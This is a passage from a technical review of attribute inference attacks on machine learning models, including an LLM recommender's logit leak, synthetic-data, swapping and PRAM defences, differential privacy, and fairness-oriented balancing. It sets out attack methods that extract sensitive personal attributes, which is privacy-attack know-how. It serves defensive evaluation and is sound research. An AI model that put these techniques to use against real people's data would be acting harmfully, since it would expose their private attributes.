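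TallRec describes the user's history entirely in words. CoLLM adds vectors from a conventional recommender, and Wang and colleagues argue that these interfere with the reconstruction. This is plausible, but the systems also used different language models (LLaMA for TallRec and Qwen for CoLLM), so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in reconstruction was due to the vectors.

A poor recommender leaked almost as much as a good one. When the researchers damaged TallRec's training data, its AUC at predicting what users would like fell from 0.66 to 0.59, but the attacker still recovered 63% of the film titles and the right age and gender in 83% of cases. This differs from classifiers trained on tables, which leaked little when they had learned little, because the recommender's attacker sees thousands of scores per query instead of one label. Those scores carry traces of the prompt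 whether or not the recommendation is good.

This attack puts the service's current users at risk, whether or not their data trained the model. An owner should first check whether the logits ever leave a protected server. If outsiders see only a "yes" or "no", the attack lacks the logits it needs, though the attacks on recommendation lists may still apply to whatever the service displays.

Two later papers address related risks. *PGPO* (2026) cites the attack as a reason to protect such a recommender's inputs, and focuses on disguising item descriptions. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) considers items rather than users, and examines whether someone who obtains the vectors a language model produced for a catalogue can tell which item each one represents.

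## Protecting a model by changing its training data

The clearest leaks in the earlier tests came from models that had memorised their training records. One defence is to train the model on altered or artificial records, so that it has less information about any real person to memorise.

### Synthesis, swapping and post-randomisation

A common way to make synthetic data is to generate one column at a time, each depending on the columns before it:

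Pr[x₁, …, xₙ] = Pr[x₁] × Pr[x₂ | x₁] × … × Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁]

For each column after the first, the generator uses the real data to train a decision tree that predicts the column from the earlier ones. It then runs each artificial record through the tree and copies a value from a random real record in the leaf it reaches.

In this example, the columns of the invented ten-person survey are taken in the order sex, education, marriage, film answer. Half the respondents are men, three of the five men went to college, all three are less happily married, and two of the three said "yes". An artificial record therefore matches Ben and Dev on all four columns with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.2, which is exactly their share of the real table. Trees this detailed copy the original closely, but a stopping rule makes them coarser. If every endpoint must hold at least five people, each tree can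 split only once, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.1.

Swapping exchanges the values of a column between records. The survey would still have two "yes" answers, but Ben's might move to Edith's row. This preserves the column's marginal distribution but breaks its links with the other columns. Conditional swapping exchanges values only between people with the same label, so both "yes" answers would stay among the less happily married.

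Post-randomisation, or PRAM, changes each value at random with probabilities set out in a transition matrix. Here is one for the film answer:

| True answer | Becomes "yes" | Becomes "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "no" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people said "yes". The matrix changes 80 of their answers to "no" and 80 of the other 800 answers to "yes", so the number of "yes" answers stays at 200. But only 120 of the 200 recorded "yes" answers are now true, so someone who finds Ben's row and reads "yes" can be only 60% sure of it. The correlation between the film answer and any other column falls by half, because the probability of a recorded "yes" is now 0.6 for people who said "yes" and 0.1 for people who said "no", a difference of 0.5 instead of 1.

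### The Dutch relocation model

In *Exploring Privacy-Preserving Techniques on Synthetic Data* (2023), Slokom, de Wolf and Larson tested these methods on a model that a government institute would like to share. The model uses Dutch register data to predict whether a person will move house within two years. The researchers trained a random forest on records of 76,904 people from 2013, with 40 attributes each, and tested it on 77,495 records from 2015.

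The attacker could query the model without limit and knew the marginal distributions. The attacker knew whether each target had moved, along with their non-sensitive attributes, and tried to infer gender, age group and income band. There were 2,904 targets in each of three groups:

- people in the training data, described by the 2013 details that trained the model
- people in the training data, described by their 2015 details, some of which had changed
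- people new to the country in 2015, who were not in the training data.

The second group is an unusual addition, useful because it shows whether an attacker needs the exact record used to train the model or only roughly correct facts about the person.

| Precision on the original model | Gender | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the marginals alone | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Fredrikson attack, 2013 details | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
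| Fredrikson attack, 2015 details | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Fredrikson attack, newcomers | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Label-only attack, 2013 details | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Confidence-score attack, 2013 details | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The label-only attack here is simplified. If exactly one value gives the right label, the attacker picks it. Otherwise, the attacker guesses from the marginal distribution instead of training a second model.

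The Fredrikson attack exposes far fewer people than its scores suggest, even though it seems to expose most people in the training data. Its success mostly disappears for the other two groups, which indicates memorisation.

### How many people the model exposed

The corrected version of *When Machine Learning Models Leak* (Slokom, de Wolf and Larson, 2022), an earlier paper on the same model, counts the people for whom only one value gave the right label and reports how many of those values were true.

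| Right guesses where a single value fits | Gender | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on original data** | | | |
| 2013 details | 92 of 92 | 37 of 38 | 37 of 37 |
| 2015 details | 42 of 86 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 31 |
| Newcomers | 148 of 281 | 16 of 72 | 24 of 58 |
| **Model trained on synthetic data** | | | |
| 2013 details | 35 of 79 | 7 of 17 | 6 of 27 |
| 2015 details | 35 of 59 | 8 of 28 | 4 of 25 |
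| Newcomers | 59 of 124 | 13 of 47 | 16 of 57 |

An attacker with the 2013 details could be certain of the gender of 92 people, about 3% of the group. For the other 2,812, both genders produced the same label, so the Fredrikson attack guessed the more common gender and was right about half the time. Its overall accuracy can't have been much more than 52%.

The score of 0.76 is almost certainly an average of two precisions, one for each gender. Suppose 46 of the 92 people are of the less common gender. The attack predicts that gender only for those 46 and is right every time, for a precision of 100%. It predicts the other gender for the remaining 2,858 people and is right about 51% of the time. The average is 75.4%, close to the published 75.6%. The high scores for age and income probably arise in a similar way.

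So the model had a narrow but severe leak, like the decision tree trained on the steak survey. But an attacker who uses details recorded two years after the training data guesses gender no better than a coin toss, even for people in the training data.

The 24 correct incomes among 58 newcomers probably don't show population inference, even though guessing from the marginals scores only 0.20, because newcomers' incomes are probably very similar. The Fredrikson attack's income score for this group was 0.1452 whichever data trained the model. Guessing the same income band for everyone would give that score if about 73% of newcomers belonged to that band, since 0.726 divided by five bands is 0.1452. If so, 24 of 58, or 41%, is worse than a constant guess.

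### An attack that was wrong too often

The confidence-score attack had an average precision of only 0.32 for gender, and Slokom and colleagues conclude that it leaked the least of the three attacks. But if the model leaked nothing about gender, the attacker's precision would be about 0.50, and a score far below that also carries information. An attacker who reversed every guess would raise the average precision to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

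The attacker has to discover that the guesses need reversing. Someone who already knows the gender and 2013 details of 50 people in the training data could find this out by testing the attack on them. It would get about 16 right, compared with about 25 by chance, which is low enough to arouse suspicion. Reversing the guesses would not help against newcomers, for whom the score was 0.49.

Age and income have too many values for an attacker to find the right one by simply reversing a wrong guess. An attacker who knows that a guess about income is almost always wrong can rule out one band of five, and a random choice among the other four would be right about 24% of the time instead of 20%.

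The scores of 0.01 for age and 0.05 for income suggest a better way to exploit the model. The attack is supposed to pick the value that makes the model most confident in the right label, but it almost never picked the true value. This could happen if the program compared the model's confidence that a person will move, whichever label the model predicted. Most people stay, and for them such a program would pick the value that fits worst. If this is the explanation, a corrected attack could work well on all three attributes and expose far more than the 92 people. An owner who sees a score well below chance should check the code and run the attack again with the choice reversed before calling the model safe.

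### What protection achieved and what it cost

Synthesis removed the attacker's certainty. For people with 2013 details, single-value guesses about gender fell from 92 right out of 92 to 35 out of 79, which is slightly worse than chance. The Fredrikson scores fell too:

| Fredrikson attack, 2013 details | Gender | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic data | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
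| Synthetic data with swapping | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic data with PRAM | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The 0.35 for income is still above the baseline of 0.20, but it's weak evidence of a remaining leak. If the attack predicts one of the five income bands only once and happens to be right, that band scores 100% and adds 0.20 to the average. The single-value guesses about income were right for only 6 of 27 people, which is close to chance.

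Synthesis preserved general patterns, as it is designed to. For people in the training data, 15 of the 45 single-value guesses about age (33%) were right, using either year's details, against about 12% by chance. The confidence-score attack's age score was also still low, at 0.07. Swapping and PRAM raised it to 0.12, the same as guessing from the marginals. This suggests that synthesis dealt with memorisation, and that swapping and PRAM removed most of what the model had learned about how age relates to moving.

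The cost depended heavily on the method. In the 2015 test data, 13,225 people had moved.

| Training data | Movers correctly predicted | Stayers wrongly predicted to move | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,548 | 2,363 | 0.24 |
| Synthetic, decision trees | 2,597 | 2,422 | 0.24 |
| The same with swapping | 2,394 | 2,096 | 0.24 |
| The same with PRAM | 2,587 | 2,426 | 0.24 |
| The same with conditional swapping | 191 | 566 | 0.02 |
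| Synthetic, CTGAN | 70 | 63 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, CTGAN with differential privacy (ε = 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The original model found only about a fifth of the people who move, but training it on data altered by synthesis, swapping or PRAM hardly made it worse. Conditional swapping left it almost useless, and with data from the differentially private generator it predicted "stays" for everyone. The last result is weak evidence about differential privacy because CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, had already ruined the model without added noise.

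It is harder to understand why conditional swapping failed, because the method keeps each attribute's link with the label, which ordinary swapping breaks. Slokom and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. Other model owners should test the method before ruling it out.

If scrambling gender, age and income barely affects the predictions, the model may not need these columns. Slokom and colleagues did not test a model without them. Dropping the columns would leave a black-box attacker with no sensitive values to vary in the model's input, although other columns could still act as proxies for them.

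### Scores for individuals

Slokom and colleagues also calculated correct attribution probability (CAP) for each target, using the Fredrikson attack's guesses as the published values. They report that up to about 92% of people were protected and the other 8% were at high risk. They suggest that the protected models kept some information about the original data.

Their counts don't support that suggestion. After protection, between 330 and 418 of the 2,904 people with 2013 details (11% to 14%) had a CAP of 1 for age. Guessing age from the marginals would be right for about 12%. With so many known attributes, almost everyone has a unique key, so a person's CAP is usually 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it's wrong. Most of the people who appear exposed may therefore be people whose age the attacker guessed correctly by luck.

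### A conclusion that changed

The first version of *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, published in 2022, concluded that synthesizing the training data did not help. It used a different attack, on a decision tree, in which the attacker trained a classifier on people whose gender was known and used it to infer the gender of others, with or without the target model's predictions.

| Accuracy on gender, 2013 details | Without the target model | With the target model |
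|---|---|---|
| Tree trained on original data | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Tree trained on synthetic data | 62.6% | 63.0% |

The target model added less than one percentage point in either case, about as much as the variation between runs, so the attack had found no clear leak for synthetic data to reduce. The corrected version used the simplified label-only attack and a random forest instead, and concluded that a model trained on synthetic data leaks the same amount or slightly less.

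The correction also dropped a useful baseline, imputation from the other attributes, which inferred gender correctly for 61% of people. The later studies compare their attacks only with the 50% accuracy of guessing from the marginals. The label-only attack was right for about 52% of people, so across the whole group it did worse than an attacker with good outside data and no model. The 92 certain guesses are still a leak, because an attacker using imputation can't identify which guesses are certain.

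### Rebuilding a column from synthetic data

A model trained only on synthetic records can reveal about real people only what the synthetic table contains about them. Attacks on the table therefore set an upper limit on what any attack on the model could extract, even with white-box access. These attacks matter more directly if the owner also publishes the table.

In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) test whether a synthetic table leaks information from an individual's record. They pick a person whose known attributes are unique in the data, replace that person's sensitive value with the result of a coin toss, and then generate the synthetic table. No general pattern can predict a coin toss, so an attacker without the synthetic table is right 50% of the time, and any higher accuracy must come from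 the person's own record.

The attacker knows every column except the sensitive one for everybody in the original data. This is a demanding assumption, but it can hold if an agency has already published the other columns. The attack combines many small statistics:

1. For each pair of known values, find the share of matching synthetic records that have the sensitive value.
2. Multiply it by the number of real people with that pair, to estimate how many of them have the sensitive value.
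3. Give every real person a number between 0 and 1, choosing the numbers so that their totals fit all the estimates as closely as possible.
4. Round each number to get a yes or a no.

Suppose a synthetic version of the invented survey shows that two thirds of college-educated men said "yes", and no men aged 45–60 did. The real survey has three college-educated men, Ben, Dev and Femi, so two of them must have said "yes". Femi and Jonas are the men aged 45–60, so neither of them did. The two who said "yes" must therefore be Ben and Dev.

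The researchers ran the test 500 times on samples of 1,000 records from a census survey and from a log of fire service calls. The attack worked best against RAP, a generator that adjusts artificial records until their statistics match those of the real records.

| Synthetic records released | Census survey | Fire service calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

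More synthetic records give more precise statistics, which help both honest analysts and attackers. A privacy test on a small synthetic sample can therefore understate the risk of a large release. The same applies when an owner generates a very large table to train a better model, although an attacker would then have to extract the statistics through the model.

None of the generators without differential privacy kept the best attack below 60% accuracy while keeping the average error in published counts below 20%. CTGAN resisted the attack but, as in the Dutch study, its data was poor. A differentially private version of RAP with ε = 10 reduced the attack's accuracy on the census survey to about 49%, no better than chance, but also made the data less accurate. Differentially private RAP offered a better balance of privacy and accuracy than the ordinary generators only on the census survey,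 and only with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 100.

### Choosing a generator

*SoK*, the June 2026 study whose memorisation test an earlier section described, ran fourteen attacks on thirteen generators, nine of them in its main comparison. In most of the attacks, the attacker simply trains a classifier on the released table and uses it to fill in the hidden attributes of real people.

The choice of generator mattered far more than the choice of attack. On 10,000 Adult records, the three best attacks on any one release were usually within a few points of each other. The same random forest attack had very different results on different releases:

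| Release | Weighted accuracy, averaged over hidden attributes |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | about 10% |
| MST, a differentially private generator, ε = 0.1 | 16.0% |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1% |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 25.4% |
| Synthpop | 28.8% |
| TabDDPM | 38.9% |
| Cell suppression | 52.3% |

The Dutch researchers used the Synthpop software. Its small gap of 1.6 points in the memorisation test fits their finding that synthesis removed the guesses that were certain.

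The Dutch researchers swapped values in records that were already synthetic. Swapping looks much worse when the publisher applies it to real records. A table protected by rank swapping, which exchanges similar values, had a gap of 13.1 points because most of its columns still held their original values.

For all six differentially private generators, most of the reduction in risk came from setting ε below about 10. Raising ε from 10 to 1,000 helped attackers by at most 3.5 points, probably because these generators preserve only certain statistics, however little noise they add. The formal guarantee at ε = 1,000 is close to meaningless, so this levelling-off does not guarantee protection against stronger attacks.

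Average scores again don't show which groups are more exposed. TabDDPM exposed people with unusual combinations of known attributes 3.4 times as much as everyone else, and American Indian and Alaska Native people about seven times as much as white people. Synthpop exposed unusual and typical people about equally.

*SoK* also tested the linear attack and found that it usually did no better than a random forest. With 1,000 Adult records, the linear attack scored 63.3% on income and the forest scored 67.0%. These results are compatible with those of Annamalai and colleagues, whose coin toss removed the general patterns that classifiers exploit. Their largest gain was also against RAP, which *SoK* did not test. An owner can run both attacks, since they detect different kinds of leak.

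### Records blended from neighbours

Some synthetic data generators blend a few real records instead of fitting a statistical model. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, 2026) examines three used for health data: SMOTE, Avatar and Simulant. Each starts from one real person's record, finds the k most similar records, and combines their values.

SMOTE creates an artificial record by picking a random point on the line between two real patients' records. From a patient aged 40 who takes 4 mg of a drug and another aged 50 who takes 6 mg, it might produce one aged 43 who takes 4.6 mg. If several artificial patients lie on one line and several more lie on another, the point where the lines cross may be a real patient whose record SMOTE used to produce both groups.

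Avatar with k = 2 also blends two people, and researchers have used this setting to publish data on patients with multiple sclerosis. Lautraite and colleagues adapted the line-crossing attack to it. On a breast cancer dataset of 449 people, the attack rebuilt 122 real records (27%), and about 80% of the records it produced were real. The attack did badly on two larger datasets, where at most 6% of the records it produced were real, even after the researchers filtered out the less likely ones.

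Blending more people into each record helps protect privacy, but not reliably. With k = 10, an attacker who held the entire original dataset could match between 10% and 29% of Avatar's records to the person each one started from, compared with well under 1% by random guessing. Lautraite and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic, but the result shows that the records can retain identifying information. Raising k also made the breast cancer data less useful, as the accuracy of a diagnostic model trained on Avatar's output fell from 93% at k = 2 to 78% at k = 20.

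Their attribute inference test includes the baseline missing from the later Dutch studies. They split the real data in half and generated synthetic records from one half. They then tried to infer each attribute of the people in that half, using either the synthetic records or the real records of the other half. The table shows the share of attributes for which the synthetic records worked better than the real ones.

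| | Avatar | SMOTE | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| HIV trial | 88% | 100% | 28% |
| California housing | 78% | 89% | 0% |

An attacker should learn the general patterns at least as well from good outside data about the same population as from synthetic data. Where the synthetic records work better, they probably contain information about the specific individuals in the original data. The percentages are shares of attributes, so they don't show how large the advantage was.

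Publishers often rely on a quicker check that measures how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. Avatar's developers use a "hidden rate", the share of people whose nearest synthetic record is not the one generated from them. A high rate suggests that the data is safe, but the attack rebuilt more than a quarter of the patients' records from the breast cancer data with k = 2, where the hidden rate was 98%.

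## Protecting a model during training and when it answers

An owner who wants to train on the real records can instead change the training procedure, or leave the model unchanged and restrict its answers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Here the computation is a training procedure, A, and its result is the trained model. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set Y of possible models,

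Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y]

Suppose S contains Ben's record, S′ has Karl's in its place, and ε is 1. If an attack would guess "yes" for Ben from 10% of the models trained on S′, it would guess "yes" from at most 27% of those trained on S (0.10 × 2.72). A smaller ε lowers this limit. Many implementations use a slightly weaker version, which adds a small failure probability, δ, to the limit.

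The procedure achieves this by adding random noise. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, list three places to add it: the function that training minimises, each training step, or the finished model. Developers of neural networks usually add it at each step:

1. For each record, compute the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's weights to predict that record better.
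2. Clip any gradient that is longer than a set limit, shrinking it to the limit.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the number of records.
4. Adjust the weights using the result.

If the limit is 1 and the gradient from Ben's record is (3, 4), which has length 5, clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). An unusual record therefore can't influence the model more than any other record can, and the added noise hides whether even this limited influence was present.

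This protection requires more noise when the dataset is small. For each step of a logistic regression on n records, the noise has a scale of 2/(nε). With ε = 1, the scale is 0.004 for 500 patients and 0.00004 for 50,000.

Training repeats these steps many times, and each repetition weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the steps add up, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each come to 10. With newer accounting methods, developers can prove a smaller total for the same noise, so they can add less noise and still quote the same ε. Two models with the same ε may therefore not have the same protection.

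In their 2019 tests, Jayaraman and Evans found that strong privacy guarantees made the models useless, while the settings that kept accuracy acceptable had guarantees too weak to mean much. The attacks they tried extracted far less information than these weak guarantees allowed, although a better attack might extract more.

### What the guarantee limits

Yeom and colleagues prove that a membership attacker's advantage against an ε-differentially private model is at most e^ε − 1. Any attribute advantage can be turned into a membership advantage, so the limit carries over to attribute inference:

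A-in − A-out ≤ e^ε − 1

The proof replaces Ben's record with a random person's and retrains the model. The new model is trained without Ben's record, and by the definition of differential privacy, the swap can change the probability of any guess about him by a factor of at most e^ε.

Two success rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so this limit is useful only when ε is below about 0.69. Applying the definition to wrong guesses as well as right ones gives a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

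| ε | e^ε − 1 | Tighter limit on attribute advantage | Highest possible success on training records if the attack is right about 60% of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 points | 5 points | 64% |
| 1 | 172 points, so no limit | 46 points | 85% |
| 3 | 1,909 points, so no limit | 91 points | 98% |

These are worst cases, and a real attack may fall far short of them. But showing that ε = 3 proves very little about attribute inference, so the owner needs to test the model.

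None of these figures limits *A-out*, the attack's success on outsiders. In the invented clinic described earlier, attribute advantage was zero although the attack beat imputation by 30 points. With enough patients, a model with ε = 0.1 could still learn the same pattern and expose everyone to the same guesses. Differential privacy does not limit this population inference because its definition compares a model trained with Ben's record to one trained without it, and both learn the pattern from everyone else.

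Avoiding overfitting does not replace the privacy guarantee. Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training program that plants secret responses in a model. Someone who knows the secret can send special queries and find out who was in the training data, even though the model performs about as well on new people as one trained normally. An owner who uses somebody else's training software therefore has to trust it, because good accuracy does not rule out this kind of tampering.

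### Tests on hospital and census records

Jayaraman and Evans tested two defences against their white-box neuron attack, which is used to identify Hispanic patients in Texas-100X and Asian people in Census19. One was differentially private training with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The other was removing the most exposed people with the sensitive value from the training data and retraining the model. The table shows PPV for the attack's top 100 guesses.

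| Data and number of outside records | Ordinary training | Exposed records removed | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X, 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Texas-100X, 500 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Texas-100X, 50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Census19, 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Census19, 500 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Census19, 50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Neither defence stopped the attack. On Census19, private training seemed to help it slightly. The ten neurons the attack used had an average correlation of 0.38 with being Asian, up from 0.29 without private training. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise may have strengthened this correlation by accident. The margins of error overlap, so the increase is weak evidence that private training helps the attack.

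Removing records was unlikely to work because it left the general patterns in the data almost unchanged. On average, the researchers removed 39 of 50,000 Texas records and three Census19 records. Most of the removed Texas patients stayed exposed, and others became exposed for the first time.

Private training did protect against a very simple membership attack from Yeom and colleagues, in which the attacker guesses that a person was in the training data whenever the model labels that person correctly. The attack's advantage equals the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on new people. That gap was 15 points for the ordinary Texas model (61% against 46%) and zero for the private model, which was 30% accurate on both. The hospital would have lost about a third of the model's accuracy on new patients to prevent this attack, and the neuron attack would have worked as well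 as before. On Census19, private training did not reduce accuracy on new people, but the ordinary model's gap was only two points.

*On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* showed that a model vulnerable to membership inference may still resist attribute inference. An attacker comparing two versions of a person's record has to tell a training record from others close to it. *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this harder task "strong membership inference".

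An owner should still run the attribute tests, because a badly overfitted model, such as the decision tree trained on the steak survey, can be an exception. For a numerical attribute, the owner should also count near misses. If Ben earns $52,000, a guess of $50,000 is wrong on a strict count but close enough for most people who would want to know his income.

### What private dosing would do to patients

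The 2014 warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues measured how privacy protection affected strokes, bleeding and deaths, instead of measuring lost accuracy. It tested two differentially private methods at values of ε from 0.25 to 100. One adds noise to the function that training minimises, then fits a linear regression. The other publishes a noisy table of counts, from which anyone can build a dosing model.

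Private regression at ε = 1 cut the attack's advantage over always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant from about 22 points to 5. At that setting, the attack also worked equally well on patients inside and outside the training data. The gap between the two groups returned at ε = 5, and by ε = 20 the results differed little from the ordinary model's. The noisy counts leaked more than the private regression at every ε, so an owner can't judge how exposed people are from ε alone.

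The fall from 22 points to 5 is much larger than the 3 points or so that came from memorisation. The noise must therefore have also damaged what the model learned about the general link between the gene and the dose. Doctors need that link to choose a dose, and the guarantee is not meant to hide it.

To find out what the damage would do, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial with the 853 patients they had held out of training. It compared three ways to choose the dose for the first two days:

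- Standard care gave every patient 10 mg.
- Genetic dosing gave twice the dose predicted by the ordinary model.
- Private dosing gave twice the dose predicted by a differentially private model.

From the third day, the simulated doctors measured how quickly each patient's blood clotted and adjusted the dose by standard rules. The researchers then converted the clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

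When ε was 5 or less, private dosing significantly increased the risk of death and other bad outcomes, to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard care. Standard care starts everyone on the same dose, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so at those settings a hospital would have done better to use no model at all. Values above 5 kept the medical benefit, but attackers could still infer the gene. Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that no value of ε was suitable, and that restricting access to the model may be the best answer when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly.

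The trial was a simulation that used private methods published by 2014. The training data covered 2,644 patients, which is few for private training. A larger dataset would need less noise and might make private dosing safe for patients. But the model would then learn the link between gene and dose accurately, and an attacker could use that link to guess the genes of people both in and outside the training data.

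### Weakening the link to the prediction

Population inference depends on the link between the sensitive attribute and the label, so some defences weaken that link directly. Mutual information regularisation, which Wang, Zhang and Jia proposed in 2021, adds a penalty during training. As Kabir and colleagues describe it, training minimises

prediction loss + β × I(T; Ŷ)

where T is the sensitive attribute, Ŷ is the model's output and β sets the strength of the penalty. The mutual information I(T; Ŷ) measures how much one reveals about the other:

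I(T; Ŷ) = Σ Pr[t, ŷ] × log₂(Pr[t, ŷ] / (Pr[t] × Pr[ŷ]))

The sum covers every combination of values and is zero if the two are independent. In the invented towns used earlier to explain correlation, the film answer and marital happiness share about 0.28 bits of information in North and 0.03 bits in South.

The penalty makes attacks less successful overall but can leave some groups much more exposed than others. Kabir and colleagues therefore tried a disparity-aware version, which applies the penalty only to the more exposed group. They tested both versions on Census19 records in which the correlation between marriage and income was −0.4 for men and −0.1 for women, with β between 0.001 and 0.4. The original version narrowed the gap in exposure between men and women only when β was so high that the model lost a lot of accuracy. The disparity-aware version did slightly better against the confidence-score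 attack, but neither version narrowed the gap for the label-only attack without a large loss of accuracy.

### Balanced Correlation

Kabir and colleagues had more success by changing which records they trained on. Their method, Balanced Correlation, has three steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label in each group.
2. Find the group with the weakest correlation, and remove records from the other groups until theirs match it.
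3. Train the model on the records that remain.

They measured the gap in attack success, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed groups.

| Groups | Confidence-score attack: gap before → after | Label-only attack: gap before → after | Model accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, men and women | 12.5 → 2.1 | 15.0 → 3.6 | men 73.2% → 73.9%; women 78.2% → 77.9% |
| Census19, 51 states | 22.9 → 10.9 | 26.8 → 7.6 | 73.2% → 74.0% |
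| Texas-100X, 10 patient groups | 17.3 → 7.3 | 20.5 → 4.3 | 75.1% → 75.2% |

The confidence-score attack's success in the most exposed group fell from 73.8% to 62.9% on Census19 states and from 72.6% to 59.1% on Texas-100X. The model's accuracy hardly changed, although the test on men and women used only two thirds of the original training data. For comparison, a standard fairness method left a gap of more than 11 points between men and women and reduced the model's accuracy for women to 70.3%.

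The two invented towns show why accuracy can survive and what the method fails to hide. North town has a correlation of 0.6 and South town 0.2. To match them, the owner removes 50 of the 80 less happy people in North town who said "yes", and 50 of the 80 very happy people who said "no":

| North town | Less happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 80 → 30 | 20 → 20 |
| "no" | 20 → 20 | 80 → 30 |

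In a model that uses only the town and the film answer, balancing moves the chance of a less happy marriage in North town from 0.8 to 0.6 for people who said "yes" and from 0.2 to 0.4 for those who said "no". These match the chances in South town, so an attacker can no longer tell from the confidence scores that North town is the better target.

However, the model still predicts "less happy" after a "yes" and "very happy" after a "no", so its accuracy is the same. An attacker who guesses "yes" for less happy people and "no" for the rest still guesses correctly for 160 of the town's 200 original respondents. The attacker's success rate falls only among the 100 people who remain in the training data, to 60%. An owner who tested just those people would see a big improvement, even though the attacker could guess as well as before about the town as a whole.

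The same effect may explain some of the published improvement. If the test on men and women used the same correlations as the regularisation test, guessing marital status from income alone would be right for 70% of men and 55% of women. This 15-point gap matches the label-only attack's gap before balancing. Balancing removes the gap from the training data regardless of how much information the model leaks. The owner should therefore test the attack on all the original records, including those that balancing removed.

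Balanced Correlation also can't reduce any group's correlation below that of the least exposed group. If that group's correlation is 0.4, every group is left with a correlation of 0.4. Balanced Correlation suits a model that returns labels better than one that returns numbers, because weakening the link between a gene and a drug dose would change the doses.

### Withholding scores and limiting queries

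A model that returns only labels, or rounds its confidence scores, gives attackers less information. Suppose the model predicts the right label for Dev with either film answer, with a score of 0.93 for "yes" and 0.91 for "no". An attacker using the confidence-score attack would choose "yes". If the model rounded scores to one decimal place, both would be 0.9 and the attacker would have no reason to prefer either answer. Rounding doesn't protect Ben, because only "yes" gives the right label for him.

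The label-only attack uses this kind of difference. In Kabir and colleagues' tests on three datasets, its accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the confidence-score attack's. Hiding scores still has some value because an attacker who knows about only one victim can't train the label-only attack's second model, and the published method of ranking groups by exposure needs confidence scores.

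A query limit hinders someone attacking a whole table but does little to protect a single victim. An attacker can also use fewer queries by targeting the most exposed people. Attacking all 35,222 people in the Adult data takes 70,444 queries, but an attacker who used a random tenth of them to rank the groups, then attacked only the most exposed tenth, would need about 14,000. The model's owner could also look for pairs of queries that differ in one sensitive field, but an attacker might spread them over several accounts. None of these restrictions works once someone has downloaded the model.

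### Giving the same answer to similar people

*Robust Privacy* protects the person whose data the model takes as input. If a wide range of ages would have produced the same recommendation, someone who sees it learns less about the user's age.

A record x satisfies (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same label to every record within distance R of x. An attacker who sees only the label can then barely tell x from those neighbours. With α = 0.01, an attacker guessing between two of these records would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

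The method gets this stability by smoothing the model's answers. For each query, the server makes thousands of copies of the record, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the model predicts most often. The certified distance is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the most common label occurs, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 1 and the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 1.28.

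The researchers tested this on 100,000 medical insurance records, using a model that predicts whether a person is at high risk. The attacker knew everything except the person's age, saw a high-risk label, and searched for the lowest age that would still produce it. The upper end of the range was fixed at 60. These are the results with 5,000 noisy copies per query:

| Noise, σ | Model accuracy | Median range of possible ages |
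|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 23.5 years |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 23.4 years |
| 0.6 | 92.9% | 27.7 years |
| 1.0 | 84.2% | 30.0 years |

The strongest setting widened the range by only six and a half years and reduced accuracy by nearly 16 points. Using more copies at the same noise level improved privacy and accuracy but increased the computation needed for each answer. The test had no imputation baseline, so it doesn't show how well the attacker could have guessed someone's age from their blood pressure, medication and other known details alone.

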